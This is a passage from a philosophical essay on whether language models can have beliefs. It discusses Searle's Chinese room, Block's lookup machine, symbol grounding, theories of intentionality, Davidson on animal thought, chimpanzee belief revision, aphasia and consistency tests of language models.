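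Critics at Berkeley rejected the second premise. They argued that the man is only part of what runs the program, and that the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered this *systems reply* by saying that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

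In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy called the man in the Chinese room Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy argued that Jekyll does, if certain other conditions for understanding are met. Searle had already considered a similar reply. He wrote that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if a program with suitable inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the man's stomach understands things, because we can also describe digestion as information processing.

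The stomach is a weak objection, since stomachs don't answer questions about restaurants. Searle's other point begs the question. It describes what the man notices as he follows the rules, but McCarthy had already agreed that the man understands nothing. David Cole made a similar point with a thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, in which each of his neurons is conscious. None of the neurons understands English, so they might find it incredible that together they produce someone who does, but they would be wrong.

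Our intuitions about a system this large are also hard to trust. Suppose the rules are those of a language model with 70 billion weights. Such a model needs roughly two steps of arithmetic per weight for each token, so at one step a second the man would spend more than 4,000 years on every token. It isn't obvious what we should say about a man who could do that in his head. None of this shows that the system understands Chinese, though, and Searle is right that good answers can't prove it does when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

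The *robot reply*, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs. Searle answered that some of the symbols entering the room could come from the camera, and some of those going out could move the robot's arms. The man wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before. Searle also observed that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols, because the reply adds causal relations with the world. Many of his opponents would readily accept this. If what a state is about depends on how it is connected to things outside, the man's ignorance of the camera doesn't settle what the robot's states are about.

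In the *brain-simulator reply*, other critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. They asked how the speaker could understand Chinese if that machine doesn't. Searle replaced the computer with a network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse and the man opens and closes valves according to the rules. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing without copying the brain's power to cause understanding. We still need to know whether simulating understanding is more like simulating an adding machine, which produces correct sums, or simulating a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

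### What the room would show about belief

If the Chinese room argument works, the man in the room can hand out the Chinese for "He didn't eat the hamburger" without believing anything about a hamburger. It would follow that nothing has a belief merely because it runs a certain program.

Searle's argument doesn't imply that machines can't have beliefs, and he didn't think it did. He said that we are machines, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think. He allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. He even accepted that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because he supposed that our brains fit that description. He denied only that something could think *solely* because it runs the right program. It would also need causal powers equivalent to the brain's.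 He never said exactly which powers these are, so nobody can tell whether a data centre has them by inspecting it.

The argument is also about understanding a language, which may not be necessary for having beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sophisticated robot might have beliefs and desires at the level of a dog without understanding any human language. But if a program only prints sentences and doesn't understand them, it is hard to say what it could have beliefs about.

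### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be intelligent and the other not.

Ned Block's main example, from 1981, is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its lines. McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956. The programmers store every possible one-hour typed conversation between a judge and the machine in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

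The machine would tell the judge that Canberra is the capital of Australia, explain where the parliament sits and admit any mistake it made. It would seem to have Schwitzgebel's belief\*, at least for an hour. But the only connection in it between its answers about the capital and the parliament is that the programmers found both sensible. To make it answer like someone who thinks the capital is Hobart, they would have to replace a vast number of entries.

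Nobody could build this machine. Suppose that the judge has only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn and speaks thirty times. By the last turn, the number of different histories for which the machine needs a reply is

$$1000^{30} = 10^{90}$$

The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms, too few to store Block's full list of replies. Any machine that could actually exist therefore has to work out many of its replies from something more compact, so a long and varied conversation is still evidence about how the machine produces them. This doesn't refute Block, who needs only a possible case to show that good conversation doesn't *logically* guarantee intelligence.

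Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. On this view, the machine isn't answering the judge, just as an actor playing a geography teacher isn't telling the audience about Australia. That seems right, but we know that the suitor is reciting only because we know where his lines come from. If the whole history of the words counts as behaviour, Ben-Yami and Block may not disagree about much.

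A language model is far too small to be Block's machine. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce sentences that don't occur in the training text. Some networks start out working like a table and then change. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where five hours after nine is two. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on the new ones too. The researchers found that it was now placing the numbers on a circle and adding them by moving round it.

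A network doesn't have to work by lookup, but a sceptic can still argue that a language model fills in the gaps between examples it has memorised, and fails when a question is too unlike any of them. Models' sensitivity to small changes in wording fits this view. Each model would have to be tested to find out how different a question can be from its examples before it fails.

### The octopus and the dictionary

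Suppose the man in the Chinese room finds a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads him only to more symbols, never to the things the words refer to. This illustrates what Stevan Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990, which is how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them and not only to the people who interpret them. A network that has learned only from text seems to be in much the same position as the man with the dictionary.

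In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus listens in and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can imitate either person, though it has never seen anything on the islands. Then one islander invents a catapult and tells the other about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't understand what a catapult is, because it has no way to connect the words with the things they refer to.

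Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about what the octopus can represent, but they think the story is too quick to rule out that it could form hypotheses. Physicists have beliefs about particles they can't see because these explain what they can see. Similarly, a sufficiently clever octopus could suppose that there are creatures at the ends of the cable who live among solid objects and throw some of them. Its only evidence would be the messages, but that might be enough. This assumes that the octopus can already think about creatures and objects. An octopus has a body and has presumably thrown things itself, which gives it an advantage over a text-only network.

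Another answer, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, is that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, so a word can have meaning without referring to anything that exists. People understand "perpetual motion machine", for example, although there aren't any. A network could learn such roles from text. Millière and Buckner are cautious because it is unclear whether statistical patterns in text amount to the inferences that are supposed to give a concept its role. It is also hard to see how roles alone could determine that the truth of a sentence about Canberra depends on one particular city.

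Many models now take in pictures as well as text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such a model can represent a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" in the same internal space, using much the same kind of network as a model trained on text alone. So even if the octopus thought experiment shows that a text-only model can't represent cats, the conclusion may not apply to models that also take in pictures. Searle would say that the pictures reach the network as more numbers, just as the images from the robot's camera reached the man as more squiggles.

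### Original and derived intentionality

The slip of paper from the pub quiz is about Canberra only because people give its words their meaning. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality. Priya's belief doesn't seem to need anyone else to give it a subject, so many philosophers say it has *original* intentionality.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, present an example from Haugeland that resembles a chatbot. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality, which means that its contents are about things only because of how we use them. Suppose someone puts its data into a computer and turns the index into a system for answering typed questions. Naive users may think they are talking to someone, but the system is still a tool, and its intentionality is still derived. The same seems to be true of a chess computer, even though it has states that represent the board and the aim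 of beating us. Many people have concluded that no artefact could have intentionality like ours. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but not really an argument.

Dennett's example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a physical state that we can take to mean "This is a quarter". If a metal slug of the right size puts it into that state, the machine has made a mistake. Then someone ships the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas. Real drinks machines couldn't tell these coins from quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. A balboa puts the machine into the same state as before, but the balboa is now correct and a quarter counts as a slug, because the machine's owners want it for a different purpose.

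Believers in original intentionality, such as Searle and Fodor, can accept all this about drinks machines but insist that people are different. They hold that if Jones is looking at an animal that is almost indistinguishable from a horse, there is a fact about whether he thinks it is a horse, and nobody's purposes can change that. Dennett denies that there is always such a fact, because he thinks people are only fancier versions of the drinks machine. He compares a shopper who writes a list with another who memorises the same items. In his view, whatever stores the items in the second shopper's brain has exactly the same status as the ink on the first shopper's list.

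The ink on a shopping list needs a shopper to read it, but nobody reads the shopper's brain. If all intentionality came from somebody's use of something, each user would need another user. Dennett avoids this regress elsewhere by arguing that natural selection, which has no purposes of its own, gave our brain states their functions. But then at least some states are about things without an interpreter, which is much of what his opponents wanted to establish. It also raises the question of whether training could do for a neural network what selection did for the brain.

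### What makes a state about something

Philosophers have proposed theories that try to explain intentionality in terms of ordinary physical facts. Goldstein and Levinstein apply several of these theories to a language model's activations, rather than to the words it prints, and think the activations largely meet the conditions of each theory. Their main example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares. The network saw only lists like "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or the board, but learned to continue them with legal moves.

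*Informational* theories start from examples such as smoke, which carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if, in suitable background conditions,

$$P(p \mid s) = 1$$

Others require only that the state makes $p$ more probable. Li's team trained *probes*, small separate programs, to guess from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activations easily meet this weaker condition, though they don't make $p$ certain.

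Critics reply that carrying information is too common to be enough for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that even the octopus carries information about the catapult. A belief must also be capable of being false, and information alone makes it hard to explain mistakes. If both flies and bees set off a certain state in a frog, we could say that the state means "fly or bee" and is always right.

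*Causal* theories add conditions about what a state does or where it comes from. Fodor required a representation to affect behaviour. A probe could pass the Othello test without showing that the network meets this condition, because the probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. To test for an effect on behaviour, the researchers changed the activations that seemed to stand for a square, and the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses those activations to keep track of the game.

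Other causal theories require the thing represented to cause the state that represents it. A photograph of one identical twin is a picture of her and not of her sister because only she was in front of the camera. Cats don't cause a language model's activations this directly. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes the activations. They add that a barometer's reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both.

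But the long chain runs from cats through people's beliefs about cats to the word "cat", so the theory must also explain why the activation is about the animal and not the word. Vision raises a similar question, because light and the retina come between Priya and the cat. However, Priya can walk round the cat, pick it up and get scratched, so many different chains lead back to the same animal, whereas in a text-only model every chain passes through words.

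*Structural* theories hold that a state represents something by having the same structure, as a map does. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early text-only model, a few example grids of zeros containing a single 1, whose position was described as north or east. GPT-3 could then correctly describe other positions as south or west. When they gave it the colour codes of some reds, it could give suitable codes for blues. It had apparently learned from text alone how directions relate to each other and how colours do.

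GPT-3 could also do the task when the experimenters rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched the usual directions. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence of a stable grasp of the structure. It also illustrates the usual objection to structural theories, because the same pattern fits the world in more than one way and the examples had to establish which direction was north. Structural matches are also easy to find. Millière and Buckner say that a match between a system's states and the world counts only if the system exploits it, and that it is controversial whether ordinary language models do so. Later research suggests that even the Othello network relies on many separate rules of thumb, which sometimes conflict, rather than a single consistent model of the board.

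*Teleosemantic* theories appeal to what a state is for. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection favoured it because it helped them catch flies. The theory can explain error as a state's failure to do its job, as when a toad snaps at a pellet. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a kind of selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that training makes changes in a chosen direction, while evolution works on random mutations.

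What the training selects for matters more. If it selects states because they help predict the next token, their function may concern tokens and not the world. According to Millière and Buckner, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer that later training on human preferences favours states that help to produce factually accurate answers. On this view, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because representation depends on the history of selection. But the people who rate answers can reward only what *looks* accurate to them, so perhaps the function of such states is to track what raters will approve of. For well-known facts such as the capital of Australia, the accurate answer and the one raters approve of will rarely differ.

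Researchers can at least test whether a model made a particular error because it misrepresented something. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe suggests that the activations at that point encode "plural". If changing them to encode "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject. Few people would call this misrepresentation a belief about grammar, but a defender of machine belief would need the same kind of result for an internal state about Canberra.

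### Do a model's words refer?

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend a more modest claim, that the words a model prints can refer to things in the world. They rely on Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still refer to him, and so can someone whose few beliefs about him are all false, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that started with Feynman. If a language model belongs to our linguistic community, it may be able to use "Canberra" to refer to Canberra without having been near it.

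Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the previous speaker, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two responses to this problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that no intention is needed, since even mechanical repetition can pass on a name.

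Words can refer to something without expressing a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a person who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud from their spelling. He has beliefs and desires whether or not the sentences mean anything when he says them. Similarly, the symbols that the man in the Chinese room hands out refer to a hamburger because Chinese speakers use them that way, though he has never heard of the hamburger.

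### A system that only predicts text

Sceptics also object that a language model doesn't need beliefs to predict the next token, which is what it is trained to do. It can do that by picking up patterns in text, so they see no reason to suppose it has any opinion about whether the text is true. Bender and colleagues expressed this idea in 2021 by calling language models "stochastic parrots".

Murray Shanahan's more careful version distinguishes the bare model, which only gives probabilities for what comes next, from the larger system that contains it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda and it answers "Burundi". Shanahan says that for the bare model, this is the same kind of task as continuing "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", or completing a sentence about Frodo's return with "the Shire". People know that Burundi is real and the Shire is imaginary, but the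 bare model's task makes no such distinction. He allows that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. For a simple question-answering program, his answer is no, because a believer must be able to tell truth from falsehood, which requires access to something outside its own words that could show it to be wrong. A person who thinks that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask a friend or go there. The word "belief" becomes more apt as engineers give a system tools, cameras or a body. By this standard, a coding agent that runs its program and sees it crash is a better candidate for having beliefs than a chatbot from 2022, although running programs mostly lets it check claims about programs.

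Belief may not require current contact with the world. A prisoner in a dark cell who can't check anything still believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan could reply that the prisoner once lived among maps and other people, and would know how to check if someone let her out. But he also holds that nothing inside a bare model can in itself be sensitive to whether the words it predicts are true, and this doesn't follow from its task being prediction.

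Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that tracking the truth might be the best way to predict the next words of a text. Natural selection favored our ancestors for having offspring rather than for being right, but animals that were right about where to find water tended to have more offspring. Similarly, representing some physics would help a network predict the next words of a physics textbook.

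However, the truth helps a network predict text only to the extent that writers tend to tell it. If everyone who wrote about Australia had thought Sydney was the capital, a network would predict their sentences best by writing "Sydney". Representing both what is true and what a particular writer is likely to say about it would help a network predict a mixture of good textbooks, bad quiz answers and novels. Or the network might predict well enough using cruder patterns in the wording.

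Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that we have to look at trained networks to find out which of these they do. In their own experiments with probes, they found the methods then in use too unreliable to tell, according to Millière and Buckner. If a network does keep track of which city is the capital, the same internal state should help it both to answer the quiz correctly and to write a convincing character who gets the answer wrong.

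## Belief without language and language without belief in people and animals

A dog that runs to the kitchen when somebody opens a tin seems to believe that food is coming, though it can't say so. A parrot may say "Dinner's ready" when nobody has cooked anything, apparently without believing it. If these cases are what they seem, a living creature can have either belief or speech without the other. Then we couldn't tell whether a machine has beliefs just from how well or how strangely it speaks.

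Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with a language can have beliefs. He would therefore have rejected Marcus's view that a thirsty dog can have them, though he would have accepted that a parrot can say words without believing what it says.

### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson made his case in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). In the later essay, he discusses a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It puts its paws on the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right.

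Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to think. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree nearby. Does the dog think that the cat climbed the oldest tree nearby? A person could believe that the cat climbed the oak without believing this, since she might not know how old the oak is, but Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question for a dog. We could say only that the dog believes *of* that tree that the cat went up it. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the tree in some way, and that to think of it as a tree it would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. There is no fixed list of these beliefs, but wherever we start, he says, we soon come to some that we have no idea how to test for in a dog.

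According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have argued that a dog may know a lot about trees, including things that people neglect, such as how trees smell and how to mark territory with them. We have no words for a dog's concepts, so our reports of its beliefs are only approximate. But if holism is true, our reports of other people's beliefs are approximate too. Roskies adds in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, it doesn't follow that beliefs require sentences, because other things might also have definite content. And if thought does need a language, that language could be Fodor's inner code, which a dog might have without being able to speak.

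Davidson conceded that these considerations suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language. He also accepted that we explain and predict what dogs do by ascribing beliefs to them, and that we have no practical alternative, but he denied that this shows that dogs have beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's path than to suppose that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. That person would be wrong, since the missile moves as it does only because its builders had the relevant desires and beliefs.

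Someone could say much the same about a language model, which prints that Canberra is Australia's capital because people who believed it wrote it down. But Davidson thought animals differ from missiles because they behave in far more varied ways and because we often have no better explanation of their behaviour than one that mentions beliefs. Language models also differ from missiles in both ways, to some extent. Nobody designed a model's answer to a particular question the way engineers designed the missile to follow heat.

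### Surprise and the concept of error

Davidson's main argument has two premises:

1. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it has a language.

Davidson uses surprise to support the first premise. Suppose Priya believes that there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised about the coin, she has to notice that what she believed was false, which is a belief about a belief. A loud bang, by contrast, could startle her whatever she believed. Davidson claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like the one about the coin, though he doesn't claim that people are always thinking about their own beliefs.

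To understand that a belief can be false, Priya needs the idea that how things are doesn't depend on what she believes. Davidson thinks people get this idea by talking to each other. If Priya and Tom disagree about whether the shop is shut, each must suppose that they are talking about the same shop and that it is either open or shut, whatever they think. He compares this to judging distance. Someone bolted to the ground could tell which direction a tree is in but often not how far away it is, whereas someone who can move can triangulate by looking at it from two places. Two creatures that can talk about the tree can similarly use their two viewpoints on it.

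Davidson put this forward as an analogy and admitted that he didn't know how to show that language is the only source of the idea of objective truth. He also wrote that there is no thought without the right complex pattern of behaviour, and that he believed only creatures with language show that pattern. This counts against the charitable reading that he meant only that we could never confirm that a speechless creature has thoughts.

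Roskies argues that no single reading of "the concept of belief" makes both premises true. On one reading, having the concept means understanding that someone can have a false belief. In the usual test, a child sees someone move a toy while its owner is away and has to say where the owner will look for it. Most children pass at about four. Yet two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be odd to deny that they have beliefs. So the first premise seems false. Some psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, but if so, the second premise is false instead.

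Suppose the concept requires only being able to distinguish how things are from how one expected them to be. In a 1992 study by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched her put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes like this. Roskies concludes that surprise doesn't require language, so on this reading the second premise is false.

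Davidson could answer that the infants were only startled. That isn't just an evasion, because it doesn't take much to detect a mismatch. For example, researchers use a language model's probabilities to measure how unexpected a token is, which they call its *surprisal*:

$$-\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

If a user types "The capital of Australia is teapot", a language model assigns the last word a very high surprisal, but few people would conclude that the model has noticed that it had a false belief. Infants' longer looking is better evidence, since infants do other things that suggest they expect objects to stay put, but it isn't clear that it shows what Davidson meant by surprise.

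Davidson also discussed an example of apparent surprise in a creature without language, from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who has never met another creature. He heats a strange metal and fails to hammer it flat. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised then he had beliefs, but thought that Weiss's description of the scene assumed what it was supposed to prove. If Davidson's two premises are true, Arthur can't have been surprised, because he has no language.

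### Chimpanzees and conflicting evidence

Researchers have since run more careful experiments of roughly this kind on chimpanzees. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested whether the animals would change their minds about where food was when they got conflicting evidence (*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, 2025). In the basic design, the experimenters gave a chimpanzee strong or weak evidence that one box contained food, for example by showing it what was inside or just shaking the box. Then they gave it stronger or weaker evidence about another box (University of St Andrews, *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, 2025).

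The researchers compared the choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. A simple model of this sort multiplies odds. Suppose that the food is equally likely to be in either box at first. Seeing food in the left box might multiply the odds in its favour by 20, and hearing the right box rattle might divide them by 4. These numbers are only for illustration, but with them the odds are

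$$\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = 1 \times 20 \times \frac{1}{4} = 5$$

So a rational chimpanzee would pick the left box whichever evidence came first. A chimpanzee that followed the latest cue would always switch, and a stubborn one would never switch. The chimpanzees behaved broadly as the model predicted, tending to keep their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and to change it when the new evidence was stronger.

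Schleihauf's team also tried undercutting the chimpanzees' evidence. After a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, the experimenter revealed either a stone inside, which could explain the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In a visual version, the chimpanzee learned either that the food it had apparently seen was only a picture or that the screen it had looked through was clear. The animals switched to the other box significantly more often when the original evidence was undercut ($\chi^2 = 16.27$, $p < .001$), and the researchers found no difference between the auditory and visual versions. A dislike of boxes with stones in them couldn't explain the switching in the visual version.

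Hanna Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding to reasons reflectively means being aware of why you hold a belief, and that these results are evidence that chimpanzees can do it. But a chimpanzee could make the same choices without having any thoughts about its own beliefs, by keeping track of how likely each box is to contain food and lowering its estimate for the rattling box when it sees the stone. Davidson said that an animal may learn and generalise in complex ways without grasping the contrast between what is believed and what is the case, and he could have said the same of these chimpanzees. The experiments also tested how chimpanzees revise their beliefs, on the assumption that they have them.

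Still, it is hard to describe what the animals did without saying that they took the food to be in one box and then had less reason to think so. If that isn't belief, it plays much the same role. Chimpanzees, which don't use sentences, also seem to meet much of Helton's requirement that a believer be able to respond to evidence. Schleihauf suggests in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that humans are special because we give each other reasons and ask for them. Davidson also emphasised conversation, but he thought that there would be no beliefs without it.

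### People who lose language and still reason

*Aphasia* is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported on a man they called S.A., who had extensive damage to the left side of his brain. He could understand many single words but couldn't produce or understand sentences. He still did well on tests of reasoning about causes, and he could work out what someone else would wrongly expect to find in a familiar container. Davidson thought this kind of understanding needed language.

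In 2005, Varley, Siegal and two colleagues gave arithmetic problems to S.A. and two other men with severe aphasia. The men had great difficulty with sentences such as "The man killed the lion", in which only the order of the words shows who killed whom. But they had no such trouble with the order of numbers in a subtraction, and they could solve problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2). So they could still use order and nesting in arithmetic after losing the ability to use them in sentences.

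Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence in *Nature* in 2024 and argued that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people don't need it for any form of thought researchers have tested. They also cited brain scans in which the areas that respond strongly to written or spoken sentences respond little, if at all, when the same people do sums, solve logic problems or think about what others believe. Conversely, some people with developmental disorders speak fairly well but have serious difficulty reasoning.

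The aphasia studies involve few people, and these people learned to think while they still had language. Perhaps language is necessary for acquiring some concepts but not for keeping them. Deaf children who learn sign language late also tend to pass false-belief tests late, which suggests that conversation helps children understand false beliefs. So the aphasia studies don't refute Davidson, who claimed only that a thinker must have a language and denied that each thought needs a sentence to express it. He could say that S.A. once had a language and could still communicate a little. The studies don't count against Fodor either, because his inner code isn't English. They are harder to reconcile with the views of philosophers such as Carruthers, who tie at least some thinking to the language a person has learned.

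### Mrs T

Stephen Stich described the opposite case in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. As a young woman, Mrs T was deeply affected by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901, and she often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, when someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination was, and she no longer knew what it meant to die.

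Most people say that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. But suppose that belief is a relation to an inner sentence, and that this sentence survived the damage and still caused her to give the same answer. Then it isn't obvious why losing other sentences should have ended her belief. Stich concluded that what people believe, in the ordinary sense, depends on what else they believe. Mrs T lost her other beliefs gradually, so there was probably no particular day on which she stopped believing this one.

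A defender of inner sentences can reply in several ways:

- **She had only the English words.** The inner sentence may have gone, leaving a habit of answering a familiar question, much as an adult may remember a line of Latin from school without remembering what it means.
- **The sentence no longer played the right role.** Fodor's theory requires an inner sentence to be available for inferences, so one that can't lead Mrs T to conclude that McKinley is dead is no longer in her belief box.
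- **She had lost a concept.** Perhaps nobody can have the concept of assassination without knowing that it involves killing. That would make a few connections essential to the belief, and Davidson's whole web would still be unnecessary.

The reply about concepts also avoids an unwelcome result of holism, that people who know very different things about blood can't share the belief that it is red. Shakespeare presumably shared that belief with modern doctors, though he knew hardly any of what they know about blood. But the reply requires a list of which connections are essential, and philosophers have found it hard to agree on one. The reply about English words is easier to test. If Mrs T could still have given her answer in new words, or looked upset when she gave it, she would have had more than a string of sounds.

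People with *semantic dementia* may keep speaking fluently and grammatically for some time while they lose knowledge of what words mean and what things are for. A listener who heard only a few polite remarks might not notice anything wrong.

### Mahowald and colleagues on language models

Kyle Mahowald, who also worked with Lederman on libraries and librarians, applied this evidence to language models in a 2024 paper with Fedorenko and four other colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The paper distinguishes *formal* linguistic competence, command of the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional* competence, the ability to use language to get things done. A speaker needs formal competence to say "the keys to the cabinet *are* on the table" and not "*is*". Working out who could have taken the keys requires functional competence, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world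 and an understanding of other people.

In the human brain, formal and functional competence depend on largely separate systems. Mahowald and colleagues therefore warned against inferring from good grammar that a model can think, or from poor reasoning that it hasn't mastered the language. They judged that the models of the time were close to human performance in formal competence but patchy in functional competence. They expected models to need specialised training or extra modules to do better, because predicting words would not be enough.

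The judgment about reasoning is out of date. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language, and later models have gone further. The prediction about training has proved more accurate. Developers achieved much of this improvement by training models specifically on problems whose answers they could check, as in mathematics and programming.

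It is less clear that models separate language from thought as people do. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the neuroscientists' method to find units in language models that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. Switching off a small share of these units badly damaged the models' language, while switching off the same number of random units did much less harm. The researchers also looked for units specialised for reasoning and social understanding, but found them clearly in only some models. Models that reason well also tend to write out long passages of working before they answer, and often do worse without them. A model may therefore need sentences to do the kind of sums that S.A. could do without them.

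The distinction Mahowald and colleagues draw is still useful, because a model can be competent in one subject and merely fluent in another. A model that proves a difficult theorem has drawn hundreds of consequences from what it was given, so at least for that problem it isn't in Mrs T's position. The same model might name the assassin of some minor nineteenth-century politician but be unable to use that fact for anything else. To find out, we would have to ask it whether the politician is dead, as Mrs T's questioner did.

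## Tests of what language models say

Mrs T could say that McKinley had been assassinated, but a follow-up question revealed that she couldn't say he was dead. Researchers test language models in much the same way. A belief, unlike a memorised string, shouldn't depend on particular words in a particular order. If Priya believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, she can say so in other words, or in German if she speaks it. She can name the capital given the country, and the country given the capital. She will also expect the parliament to be in Canberra, and she won't change her mind just because Tom asks, "Are you sure?"

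Most theories of belief give us a reason to run such tests. A dispositionalist counts these abilities as part of the belief, while someone who follows Fodor would treat them as evidence that an inner sentence is available for the right uses.

### Rewording and consequences

Early results were discouraging. In 2021 Peter Hase and colleagues tested models with about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, and found that they answered reworded questions consistently less than 70% of the time. In the same year Nora Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, which stored a model's answers and used a separate logic program to find clashes between them, such as saying that an eagle is a bird but not an animal. The program reversed the answers that fitted worst with the rest. This made the system more consistent and accurate, but much of the consistency came from the added program.

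Current models do better, though not as well as their fluency suggests. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One such fact might be that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They first checked whether a model had stored the fact by giving it the source text up to the missing answer. Then they asked four differently worded questions without that text, two asking for the club and two for the band. They said that a model "knows" a fact only if it usually gets all four questions right.

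GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this standard, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of them. The best models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare such facts to a word on the tip of your tongue.

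A model could still pass all four questions by storing several separate strings about Oasis. That is harder if the answer was never in the training text and only follows from it. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts about made-up categories, then tested whether it could draw conclusions from them. The task was like concluding that dogs are warm-blooded from "Dogs are mammals" and "Mammals are warm-blooded".

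Training the model on the facts alone often wasn't enough for it to make these inferences. The researchers then trained it further to write out relevant facts from memory before answering. After that, it did about as well on the inferences as when all the facts were in its prompt. It also did well on a second set of facts, although it had been trained in this kind of reasoning only on the first.

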